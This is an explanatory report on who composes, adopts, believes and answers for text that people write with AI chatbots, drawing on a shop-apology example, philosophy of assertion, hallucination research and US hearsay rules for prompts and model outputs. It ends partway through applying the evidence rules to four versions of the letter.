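# Whose words are they? Attributing authorship and intent in text written by people with AI

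## What is being asked when we ask whose words these are

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets a person direct a language model by typing a request. The prompt is what the person types or supplies, and the output is the text the model produces in reply. Much of that output goes out under a human name. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) puts requests for help with writing at about a quarter of ChatGPT queries. Emails, essays, court papers and company notices therefore contain wording that comes partly from a person and partly from a model. Such co-written text can include claims, confessions or plans that neither would have produced alone. Courts, platforms and researchers have to decide what it shows about the user, the model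 and the provider (the company that makes or runs the model).

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI to "write an apology to the customer for the late delivery". The draft is polite and well organised, and includes the sentence "we knew the part was defective when we shipped it". The owner had typed nothing about a defective part. The owner skims the draft, sees an apology, and sends it.

Someone who asks whose words these are may want to know any of four things. The first is who composed the sentence, that is, who or what chose those particular words. The second is who adopted it, by signing, sending, agreeing or otherwise taking on another's words as their own. The third is whose belief, if anyone's, the sentence expresses. The fourth is who must answer for it.

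The answers differ once we fill in the facts. The model composed the sentence, and the owner adopted it, at least if skimming and sending is enough for adoption. If the owner had never heard of any defect, the sentence expresses no belief of the owner's. If a packer in the warehouse had also noticed a crack and sent the part anyway, the sentence is true because somebody covered by "we" did know, but that person did not help write the letter. The customer sees none of this and will take the complaint to the shop. Philosophers disagree about whether the owner, the model or nobody asserted anything in such a case. A court would ask the narrower question of whether the owner's conduct made the sentence the shop's own admission.

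People who write with AI sometimes treat the question of who chose the words as if it settled who is responsible for them. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help people reword their own thoughts, cites findings that users feel less accountable when a message fails and blame the AI. They may feel this way because the model did choose the words, but a shop that sends a customer an AI-written letter about a faulty part is still responsible for both the part and the letter.

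### Animator, author, principal

People had others write for them long before language models, and we already have terms for describing this. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the speaker into three roles in "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*. The animator is whoever physically utters the words. The author is whoever selected the sentiments and the wording. The principal is "someone whose position is established by the words that are spoken", a person whose beliefs the words express and who is committed to them. In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, so the single word "speaker" usually causes no confusion.

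Goffman's own exceptions include reading a deposition aloud and interpreting a speech as someone delivers it. The interpreter animates words that the original speaker is committed to and that a third person often wrote. A ghostwriter who turns interviews into a celebrity's memoir is likewise an author but not the principal. A secretary may type one letter from dictation and compose the next after being told to "send them the usual apology", and the employer signs both.

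Larsen (2024), in *Når ChatGPT tager ordet* ("When ChatGPT takes the floor"), applied Goffman's scheme to emails that people drafted with ChatGPT. Larsen treated the model as author and the user as both principal and animator, since the user says what the email is for and then sends it. That fits the shop owner well enough, except that Goffman's principal holds the belief, takes the position and bears the commitment all at once. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) describes the same role as the party socially responsible for what is said, and does not mention belief. The two descriptions usually pick out the same person when a politician reads a speech, but they may not for the defective-part sentence, because the shop is responsible for the letter whether or not anyone there held the belief. This report therefore asks four questions instead of using Goffman's three roles.

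Goffman also noticed that a principal speaks in some capacity, as a member of a group or the holder of an office, and so often says "we". The owner's letter goes out in the name of the shop, so "we knew" attributes knowledge to the business, but the owner may not know what the staff knew.

A sentence written by a human ghostwriter or secretary differs as evidence from one written by the model. If a secretary had written that the shop knew about the defect, we could ask the secretary where that came from, perhaps a file, a phone call or a bad guess. The sentence would be a clue to what somebody in the building had seen or heard. Whether the model's sentence is a clue to anything depends on how the model produced it.

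### How a prompt becomes a letter

The model receives the user's request with standing instructions that the chatbot's software puts in front of it. The provider or the deployer (the business that uses the model to serve others) writes these instructions, and the user normally never sees them. They may call for a warm tone, full answers or a certain format. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) sets out seven standing rules for a coding assistant, including bans on "I" and on expressions of feeling, and notes that such rules shift the probabilities of different outputs without guaranteeing compliance.

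The model then assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the letter is complete. If *c* stands for the instructions and the prompt together, the probability of a whole letter made of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is the product of the steps:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

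Because each step usually involves a random draw, the same request can produce a different letter the next time, with or without the defective part. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Newer models are steadier but still vary. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time, on which the best model scored 92.4 percent. An investigator who reruns the owner's prompt therefore learns what the model tends to write, but may never see the sentence again.

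The probabilities come from training. Developers first fit the model to a huge body of existing text, which is called pretraining. They then adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. This second stage, post-training, is much of the reason the model responds to a request instead of continuing it. The people who wrote the training text are therefore remote contributors to every letter. Tracing a given sentence back to them is a research problem that Wührl and colleagues call largely unsolved.

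None of these steps checks the letter against what happened in the warehouse. A model with access to the shop's files might have found an inspection note and reported it, and the sentence would then have a source, much as a secretary's would. In the example, the model had only the one line the owner supplied, so the detail needs another explanation.

Some of the letter's content comes from its form. In *Bullshit Genres* (2023), the anthropologist Gershon describes people treating ChatGPT as a "genre machine" that fills templates with content. An apology for a late delivery commonly contains a reason and an acceptance of fault, so a draft that follows the genre will include both, even though the owner gave neither.

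Why the something is so specific, and so confidently put, is a matter of statistics. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, pretraining text carries no labels marking statements true or false, so the model learns what fluent statements look like. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every training document is correct. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid, where half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor:

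error rate ≥ 2 × (missorting rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible errors, which is usually far larger. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and they argue that it is small after pretraining. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can tell correct spellings from errors and seldom misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reason one shop's parcel arrived late is harder still, because it appears nowhere in the training text.

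A model could respond to such a gap by asking the owner or leaving a blank for them to fill. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has discouraged this because most tests of models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only improve a model's score. Training can also change this habit. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model declined to answer 1 percent of the time and was wrong 75 percent of the time, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the time and was wrong 26 percent, with nearly the same share of right answers. Raters' preferences also affect how models respond. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if training rewards length and confidence over accuracy, the model increasingly produces detailed fabrications.

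Such output is usually called hallucination, meaning false content that a model presents as fact. OpenAI holds that hallucination is avoidable because a model can decline to answer, but *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs. The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in August that several chatbots still gave false answers about fake images and false claims circulating online.

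The defective-part sentence shows why "hallucination" needs a careful definition. Kalai and colleagues note that some researchers count any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination, even if it is true. By that definition, the sentence is a hallucination whatever happened in the warehouse. By the more common definition, which requires falsehood, it is a hallucination only if nobody at the shop knew. Both definitions matter to an investigator because a sentence the model made up can still be true by coincidence, and its truth would not show how it came to be written.

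### Four versions of the same letter

Prompts vary enormously in how much of the text they settle. If the owner types out a full letter and asks the model to tidy it, almost everything in the result was already in the prompt, whereas a one-line request fixes the addressee, the occasion and little else. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on AI systems for writing, coding and design, uses the term "autonomous completion" for cases where a system settles something the user never constrained, at times without the user noticing. It also distinguishes details on which any reasonable choice would do from details on which the user has a definite answer but has not conveyed it. The closing line of an apology is usually the first kind. The reason for the delay looks like the second, except that a wrong guess about it also tells the customer something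 false, besides failing to match what the owner wanted.

What the person does with the draft varies independently. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) uses two dimensions for this, how much a system changes (magnitude) and how far it does so without the user's supervision (autonomy). Four variants of the example cover most cases, and in all of them the customer receives the sentence about the defective part.

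| Variant | What the owner did | Who composed the sentence | What the sentence shows about the owner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated | Typed the whole letter, this sentence included, and asked the model to tidy the grammar | The owner | As much as in any letter the owner typed alone |
| Edited | Typed the one-line request, read the draft, rewrote the greeting and the closing, left this sentence standing | The model | Something: the owner read it and let it stay |
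| Skimmed | Typed the one-line request, glanced at the draft, sent it | The model | Very little |
| Never read | Typed the one-line request and sent the draft unread | The model | Nothing |

The large break in authorship is between the dictated letter and the other three. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of students' messages, found the same break in practice. Its participants described uses of AI ranging from correcting spelling to working out and writing the message for them. Somewhere along that range, the writer becomes a reviewer of text that the system wrote. Participants said they reviewed such text by asking whether it looked like AI and whether it sounded like them. Neither check would catch the defective sentence, which is plain and sounds like a shop owner but may be false.

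People who read a draft closely do notice what the model has added, and may reject it or be glad to keep it. Larsen had three people get ChatGPT to write most of an email for an invented situation and interviewed each afterwards. One found apologies they could not stand behind and had the model cut the draft down. Another asked for something less apologetic. One welcomed an added line about looking forward to working together, which they would have forgotten to include. All three had been told to keep adjusting until they were satisfied, so they behaved more like the owner in the edited variant than the one who skims, and three interviews are too few to establish how common either behavior is. One of the three said they had approved everything in the finished email, but that it was still probably not their words.

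Once the letter has been sent, the variants are much harder to tell apart than they are in a table. The chat log, which stores the prompts and outputs in order, would identify the dictated letter because the sentence would be in the prompt. Comparing the log with the sent letter would reveal the edits. But the skimmed letter and the unread one have identical logs and identical text. Software could keep a better record of who contributed what, though Ram and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed rarely do. Even a perfect record would not show whether the owner ever saw the sentence.

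## Philosophical accounts of who asserts a machine-drafted sentence

Suppose the shop owner admits to sending the apology without anyone at the shop reading it. The model wrote the sentence "we knew the part was defective when we shipped it." Philosophers would still disagree about who, if anyone, told the customer that the shop knew. To assert something is to put it forward as true, and people often utter sentences without doing that. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. Philosophers have long disputed what makes an utterance an assertion, and the main accounts give different results for both the model and a careless owner.

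### Belief, commitment and norms

One family of accounts ties assertion to the speaker's state of mind. The speaker need not believe what they say, since lies are assertions too, but they must be capable of believing or disbelieving it. In Paul Grice's influential version, the speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. An owner who never read the letter had no intentions about a defect, and the model may have had none either. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that training on raters' preferences does not guarantee that a chatbot will consistently favour text conveying any particular proposition. Whether models have something like beliefs is partly an experimental question. If they do not, this account implies that nobody asserted the sentence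 the customer received.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine's statements fall short of assertion because a machine cannot be insincere. If it prints something other than what its internal state calls for, it has broken down rather than lied. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, replies with a car navigation system whose engineers take money from a coffee retailer to send drivers past its stores. The directions are false by design, and Nickel counts them as insincere. That seems right, though the engineers and the retailer are the ones deceiving the drivers. The example shows that a machine can deliver insincere speech, but Williams required the machine itself to be capable of insincerity.

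On Robert Brandom's account, to assert a claim is to accept responsibility for defending it with reasons and for acting in line with it. Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks in, announces that the house is on fire and makes no move to leave. The child does not yet grasp what the words commit a speaker to. On this account, the owner's thoughts when sending the message matter less than the obligations that follow. If the customer writes back to ask how long the shop had known, the shop owes an answer.

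Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use Brandom to argue that machines cannot assert anything. Asserting is an act for which one can be held responsible, and most people who have considered the matter think that machines cannot be held responsible. The argument does not depend on how well a model reasons. A chatbot may give excellent reasons for the defective-part sentence when asked, but it still cannot be blamed if the sentence is false.

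A third approach defines assertion by the rule that governs it. Philosophers disagree about whether the rule is to assert only what one knows, what one believes, what one has good grounds for, or what is true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this approach to a model that says a meeting is at 3 PM without access to a calendar. On the paper's reading, the model asserts this improperly, because asserting something presents the speaker as being in a position to know it.

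Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also start from norms but conclude that current models do not assert. They hold that an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, this requires three things: others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. A chatbot may meet the first two conditions, since users learn how far to trust it and training adjusts it to people's ratings, but the third is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn compare the chatbot to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Nobody would say that the complaints punished the thermometer. They see little reason to think that current models are conscious or care about anything, so a bad rating does not punish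 a model in the way that losing customers punishes a shop that sends false letters.

### Could the model be the speaker?

The best argument for machine assertion comes from ordinary cases where it doesn't seem to matter who is talking. Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Either way, the announcement has the same function and travellers learn the same thing from it.

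Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, answers that people transmit knowledge to each other in a way computers do not. A cooperative speaker considers what the hearer wants to find out and tries to get it right for them. Almotahari calls this a kind of respect, and argues that respect within a shared activity must be returned, since otherwise one side is freeloading. On this view, we owe language models no such respect, so they cannot be showing us any. They are therefore not cooperating, and cannot give their word as a person does. The argument relies on the premise that we owe models nothing, and someone who doubts it could argue instead that models do cooperate and that we therefore owe them respect. Almotahari also concedes that this use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology, covering one way of passing on knowledge as seen in its most successful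 cases. The airport computer could still count as asserting under a wider definition.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever favour widening the concept of assertion. In 2021 they called existing theories "parochial", too closely fitted to incidental features of human conversation, and expected that a more abstract notion would apply to machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever never supply the new theory or show that it is better than the old ones. They propose instead that chatbots are "proto-asserters", comparable in some respects to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day. Chatbots defend what they have said and often retract it when corrected, which is a good part of what asserters do. This is a sensible description of the model, but it does little to help the customer, who wants somebody to take full responsibility for the letter.

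Whether the sentence means anything is a separate and easier question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* (2025) that words get their meaning partly from speakers' intentions, so model output has no meaning. Stone and Stojnić reply with the example of a doctor who texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for a child at school. A nurse who carries out a test at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions, because the doctor's words had a public meaning that the doctor did not intend to convey to the nurse. Likewise, a customer who reads the letter as saying that the shop knew about the defect has understood it correctly, even if nobody meant to say so.

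Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that model output is literally meaningless and tries to explain why people who treat it as meaningful are not deluded. The central example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory suggests that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. On this view, the text is a prop in a game of make-believe, much as a doll is, and players imagine a character who said those things. They can still learn from the game, as people learn from a calculator that understands no arithmetic. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) defends the related view that the personalities language models present are fictional characters the models generate.

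Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a calculator. A more basic problem for co-written text is that the customer is not making believe. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, thinking it is a person, has a false belief and is not making believe. The customer, by contrast, correctly believes that the letter comes from the shop. Fictionalism may describe the owner's session with the chatbot quite well, but it does not apply to the letter once it has been posted.

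### Speaking through a model

On Nickel's account, the machine supplies the content and form of a message, while its force (what makes it a statement, a promise or a threat) traces back to a person or company, if to anyone. In Nickel's example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and lets her choose the brand. Lisa does the talking in the shop, but questions about the purchase go to Bart. Philosophers call this proxy agency, and *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) gives everyday examples, such as a landlord who sells through an estate agent. Nickel thinks that law and custom have to settle who is responsible for what a machine says, partly because companies have a motive to obscure it. For example, an airline whose ticketing system has missed a price rise might claim that it is not bound by the sales the system made.

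The view has had many supporters. In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Green and Michel propose that artificial speakers typically act as proxies for the humans who create them, and discuss a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. Williams and Bayne report that Arora extends the view even to talking clocks and thermometers.

Critics of the proxy account doubt that a general-purpose chatbot speaks for anyone in the required sense. A provider has not endorsed each of the millions of answers its model gives, and as Stone and Stojnić note, no designer decided what any of those answers should say. Butlin and Viebahn, as discussed by Williams and Bayne, raise a further difficulty. A proxy who reads out a script only relays someone else's words, and a chatbot does more than that. But a spokesperson who is free to improvise makes their own assertions about what the principal thinks,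 so comparing a chatbot to one reopens the question of whether a machine can assert anything. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that the commitments made in speech are directed, meaning that one party owes them to another, and argues that proxies cannot close the resulting responsibility gap.

Most of these objections are weaker for the letter than for a conversation with a chatbot. The letter goes out in the shop's name, to the shop's customer, on the owner's instruction, so it is clear who the principal is and to whom the commitment is owed. Nobody would think the provider was apologising. The proxy view has trouble with the letter because a proxy's authority is limited. An estate agent authorised to sell a flat cannot include the landlord's car in the sale. The owner asked only for an apology for lateness, and the model added the confession. If a human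 assistant had done this, the owner could say that the assistant went beyond the instructions, and the assistant would have to explain. The model cannot take that share of the blame. But the owner had a chance to stop the letter before it went out, so the case for calling the owner the speaker has to rest on the owner having sent it.

### Is sending enough?

A person does not have to compose words to perform a speech act with them. In a passage that Mallory quotes, Cappelen imagines finding a piece of paper and using the writing on it to ask people for a quarter, then learning that the marks were made by spilled ink. It would be absurd to say that he had not asked for the money. A person can therefore perform a speech act with words that nobody chose, and the same should hold for words that a model generated. This supports treating the owner as the speaker in the edited variant, where the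 owner read the sentence and let it stand.

The skimmed and never-read variants are harder, because the person with the scrap of paper knew what it said. One reply is that people often accept terms of service and sign leases without reading them, and we hold them to what they signed. If reading were necessary for adoption, anyone could escape a commitment by deliberately not reading it. This is a good argument that careless signers are committed to what they sign, but it doesn't show that they believe it. Someone who signs an insurance form on which a clerk has wrongly ticked "non-smoker" has given the insurer a false statement and should answer for it. We would call them a liar only if they had noticed the tick, and careless otherwise.

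So who counts as the speaker depends on what the term is meant to establish. Sending the message is ordinarily enough to give the customer a claim on the shop. For the sentence to count as the owner's sincere statement, the owner must also have read it and at least roughly understood it. An owner might read and approve a technical explanation of the fault without understanding it, like a person reciting in a language they do not speak, except that the customer cannot tell.

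One letter can also contain some speech acts the owner intended and others the owner did not. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that a chatbot can offer only rote apologies, because apologising takes an agent with certain capacities. The owner has those capacities and did want to say sorry for the delay. It is reasonable to say that the owner apologised for the delay through the model's words, even if the owner never read the letter, but did not in the same sense confess to shipping a faulty part.

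Sparrow and Flenady worry about fairness to the person who vouches for a machine's output. Someone has to vouch for it before others can rely on it, but we may then hold that person responsible for claims they never made and had no means of checking. They also distinguish an excuse from a justification. "The machine said so" may reduce the blame on the person who vouched, but it gives no reason to believe the claim. The worry about fairness is serious for a nurse who must act on a diagnostic system that nobody on the ward can check, but weaker for the owner, who could have read a one-page letter and asked the packer.

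Some writers think that sending model text unread wrongs the reader even when the text is accurate. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because we have to hear each other's utterances as assertions, we must make sure that they are assertions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has raised a similar concern about papers that an AI writes and a person merely approves, which readers debated under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). Schwitzgebel objects to approving text with too little thought, not to all use of language models in writing. On that view, sending a letter after only skimming it is nearly as bad as sending it unread.

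### Text that the model writes on request

Companies that train models have had to take a position on part of this, because they want models to be honest and also to write fiction and advocacy. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and exempts performative ones. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true, while a performative assertion is one that both parties know does not directly express the speaker's own views. If a user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a tax, the essay does not state Claude's opinion, and Claude has not lied if it would argue otherwise when asked directly. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, reached a comparable result by making the rule against misleading users a default that the user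 could override by explicit instruction, for instance by requesting a role-play.

The distinction works well between the model and the user, who knows what was in the prompt. Someone who later reads the essay online without knowing the prompt will reasonably take its confident first-person prose as somebody's view. The model has not deceived that reader, since it was not addressing them, but the user may have, by publishing as their own opinion an argument they requested and do not accept. Speechwriters and advocates have always worked under a similar distinction, and readers mostly know that advocates are paid, but they have no such warning about an unsigned product review. A label would warn them, and the user decides whether to add one.

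The exemption also applies only to what both parties know. The user knows that the tax essay's opinions are not the model's own, but does not know that a statistic in it is invented, unless they asked for invented statistics. The sentence about the defective part is like the invented statistic. The owner asked for a letter in the shop's voice and knew that "we" did not mean the model, but did not know that the letter would contain a made-up fact about the warehouse. The words are performative because the model is writing for someone else, but they still mislead the owner about the letter's factual basis.

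### Reading for an author's intention

The customer, like most readers, will try to work out what the writer had in mind. Philosophers of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, have long asked how far readers should do this. Friedrich Schleiermacher, who shaped the modern discipline in the early nineteenth century, described two tasks for interpreters. They work from the language, the genre and their history (grammatical interpretation), and they try to reconstruct the author's intentions and creative process (psychological interpretation). Later philosophers put less emphasis on recovering an author's intention and more on what readers bring to a text.

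A reader can easily interpret the model's letter grammatically but goes wrong on the psychological task. The customer may wonder why the shop confessed and conclude that the owner felt guilty or feared a lawsuit, when the sentence came from genre conventions and random sampling. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, proposes treating model outputs as candidates that guide action only once a person has taken them up, and reserves understanding for accountable human interpreters. On this view, the intention worth looking for lies in what the owner saw in the draft and why they let it go out.

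There are good philosophical reasons to think that someone can be committed to a sentence without believing it, and that a sentence can be false even if nobody meant it. These arguments help us decide which facts to look for in this case, but someone still has to investigate whether the owner read the line about the defect or had heard from the packer about the crack.

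## How evidence law treats the prompt and the output

If the customer sues the shop for knowingly shipping a faulty part, the best evidence will be the sentence in the apology, and the shop will ask the judge to keep it from the jury. In a US federal court, the shop would begin with the rule against hearsay. This rule generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true, mainly because the other side had no chance to cross-examine the speaker.

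### The hearsay rule, step by step

Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay requires a statement, which means a person's spoken or written assertion, or conduct that the person intended as an assertion. The declarant is "the person who made the statement". A party must also be offering the statement to prove that what it asserts is true. If the customer produced the letter only to show that the shop had replied by a certain date, the letter's accuracy would not matter and the hearsay rule would not apply.

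Some statements are not hearsay when a party offers them against its opponent. *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* covers the opponent's own statements in paragraph (d)(2)(A). Paragraph (B) covers a statement the opponent "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true", and (C) covers statements by someone the opponent authorised to speak on the subject. Paragraph (D) covers statements that the opponent's agents and employees made about matters within their job while they held it.

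Lawyers used to call all of these admissions. The rule-makers dropped that word from the heading in 2011 because a statement can qualify without admitting anything, as *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* explains. The usual justification for admitting such statements is that a party can hardly complain that it could not cross-examine itself. Courts do not require the party to have first-hand knowledge either, so if an owner wrote "we knew" based on a rumour, the statement would still be admissible. But a party cannot use the exclusion to offer its own statements, as teaching notes from Indiana University point out.

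A prompt fits easily into this scheme because the user typed it, so an opponent can offer it as the user's own statement even though it was addressed to a program. If the owner had typed "the part was cracked but we sent it anyway, write something nice", the customer could show that to the jury. Prompts have already served as evidence of intent in the Rinderknecht and Krafton cases. The owner could not, however, use their own prompt that read "the part left here in perfect condition" to prove that it did. Many prompts are requests that assert nothing. "Write an apology to the customer for the late delivery" presupposes that the delivery was late but contains no claim about a defect.

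### Fax logs, storm reports and letters

The output is harder to classify, because a model is not a person and so cannot be a declarant. Courts developed their approach to machine-generated evidence in cases about much simpler machines. In the Sixth Circuit's *Brian Lyngaas v. Curaden AG* (2021), the plaintiff sued over unsolicited fax advertisements for a toothbrush and relied on computer logs of the fax numbers that had received them. The appeals court held that the logs were not hearsay, since a computer had generated them automatically and no person had made a statement. It cited earlier decisions about a Taser's data report and a spreadsheet of telephone billing data. Evidence that is not hearsay can still be excluded on other grounds, however, and the appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the logs, as the State Bar of Michigan notes in its summary.

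A Tennessee federal court extended this reasoning to AI in *Malia v. State Farm* in July 2025. An insurer offered a wind report from a system that combined storm models and AI with radar data and observations, and the policyholder objected that it was hearsay. Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* reports the court's reply that appeals courts agree "machine-generated data cannot be hearsay". By that logic, a chatbot's letter is not hearsay either, so a party could offer it without a hearsay exception.

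A fax server records an event in its own operation, so if it works properly, an entry means that a fax went through. The storm system behind the wind report instead estimated what had happened at a house from measurements of that storm. The model that wrote the shop's apology letter had no information about the warehouse. Haub Advocacy Blog, from Pace University's law school, makes a similar distinction between breathalyser readings, which it calls passive recordings, and chatbot prose, which a system composes to sound human. This difference is a strong reason to doubt the letter's accuracy but a weaker reason to call it hearsay, because hearsay requires a person who made the statement and the difference does not provide one.

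Internet Cases argues, though, that when someone gives a model factual claims to rewrite, the result may still be that person's statement in a different style. Suppose a neighbour tells the customer about a cracked box, and the customer has a chatbot turn the story into an incident report. A court should treat the report as containing the neighbour's hearsay. Judges may therefore have to assess the parts of an output separately. In the shop's letter, for example, the apology for lateness restates the owner's prompt, while the sentence about the defect has no human source.

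The committee that drafts changes to the federal rules also expects the hearsay rule not to apply to AI output. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, reasons in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That reason could support the opposite result, since courts exclude an absent witness's words because nobody can question the witness. The definition of a declarant supports the committee's view more firmly. Roth had earlier complained in *Machine Testimony* that courts force machine output into the nearest existing category, with incoherent results that leave juries poorly equipped to assess it.

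Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would change the definition of hearsay to include AI statements and let the existing exceptions determine which ones are admitted. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. Many hearsay exceptions would be difficult to apply to AI statements because, as Haub Advocacy Blog notes, they depend on a human speaker's state of mind. For instance, courts admit an excited utterance because a startled person has little time to invent things, which is not a reason to trust a model's output. The party exclusions would carry over better, because they depend on what the opposing party did. If Bellin's proposal became law, the customer would have to show that the shop made or adopted the model's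 sentence.

The customer needs that link under current law too. A letter admitted as machine output is not evidence of what anyone at the shop knew. The sentence helps the customer only if it counts as the shop's own.

### Adopting words that a model wrote

Under paragraph (B), a court looks at what a party manifested through outward conduct. The drafters' note of 1972 adds that a party ordinarily has to know what a statement contains in order to adopt it, but allows for exceptions, such as vouching in advance for an informant as reliable and informed about the facts. An owner who told customers "our AI assistant has your full order history, so go by what it tells you" would come close to that.

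Silence can also be enough. Courts ask whether the party heard and understood the statement, had a chance to respond, and would naturally have denied it if it were false. This test developed for accusations between people, and it works badly for chat logs because few people feel a need to contradict a chatbot. If a user ignores a false sentence and asks for something else, that is very weak evidence that they accepted it. A prompt that refers to the sentence may be stronger evidence. If the owner replied "make the bit about the defect sound less harsh", they had plainly read the sentence and were willing to keep it in some form.

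Copying an output into a file is ambiguous, since people save text to check it as well as to use it. Cases about forwarded emails offer guidance. In *Sea-Land Service v. Lozen* (2002), the Ninth Circuit found that an employee had adopted a colleague's email by forwarding it with a comment endorsing it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2006), a trial judge in Washington accepted as adopted only those forwarded emails whose context showed agreement. Sending a model's draft to a customer is usually stronger evidence of adoption than forwarding a colleague's email, which still carries the colleague's name. The draft goes out under the sender's name, so the recipient has no reason to think that anyone else is speaking.

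Editing tends to show that the person read the text, at least near the edits. It can also show what the person was unwilling to say. If the owner deleted a line about "repeated failures" and kept the one about the defect, the customer will argue that the owner chose between them.

Judges decide preliminary questions like these by asking whether the fact is more likely than not true. The Supreme Court set that standard in 1987, but it does not appear in the text of the rules, and Furman reports that some courts have wrongly applied a lower one. In May 2026 the committee recommended publishing an amendment that would add the standard to the rules. The customer would then have to persuade the judge that the shop probably adopted the letter, not merely that a jury could find that it did.

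Paragraphs (C) and (D) are little help with the model's own statements, since (C) requires a "person" and courts use the common law of agency to decide who is an agent under (D). Whether an AI agent's messages bind the business that runs it is a separate question. Both paragraphs can cover statements by the people in the shop. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* uses the example of a truck driver who says after a crash that he should not have been drinking. Older law excluded this statement from a case against his employer because nobody had authorised him to speak for the company, but paragraph (D) admits it. If the packer had typed "I sent out a cracked part today, should I tell someone?" into a chatbot, that prompt would be admissible against the shop on the same basis. It would be much better evidence than the letter, since the packer had seen the crack.

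### The four letters in court

Suppose the customer offers each version of the letter to prove that the shop knew.

The dictated letter is the simplest case. The owner typed the sentence on behalf of the shop, so it is the owner's statement under paragraph (A). The model's grammar corrections don't matter unless they changed the meaning, for example by dropping a "not". The chat log would make it possible to check, because the prompt contains the original wording. A court would admit this letter, and a jury could reasonably give it great weight.

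The edited letter should also be admitted. The owner adopted the model's sentence in the ordinary sense by reading it, changing the text around it and sending the letter in the shop's name. The owner can still testify that they misunderstood the sentence or assumed the model had a basis for it, since a party may contradict or explain its own out-of-court statements. That testimony affects how far the jury believes the sentence.

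The owner who skimmed the letter will say that they never took in the sentence and so lacked the knowledge that adoption ordinarily requires. The customer can answer that the owner had the whole text on screen and, by sending it, appeared to the recipient to accept all of it. The customer can also rely on paragraph (A), under which a business that sends a letter as its own has made the statement, whoever drafted it. A judge would probably admit the letter on one of these grounds. But the letter is weak evidence of what the owner knew, and the owner could use the one-line prompt to explain why.

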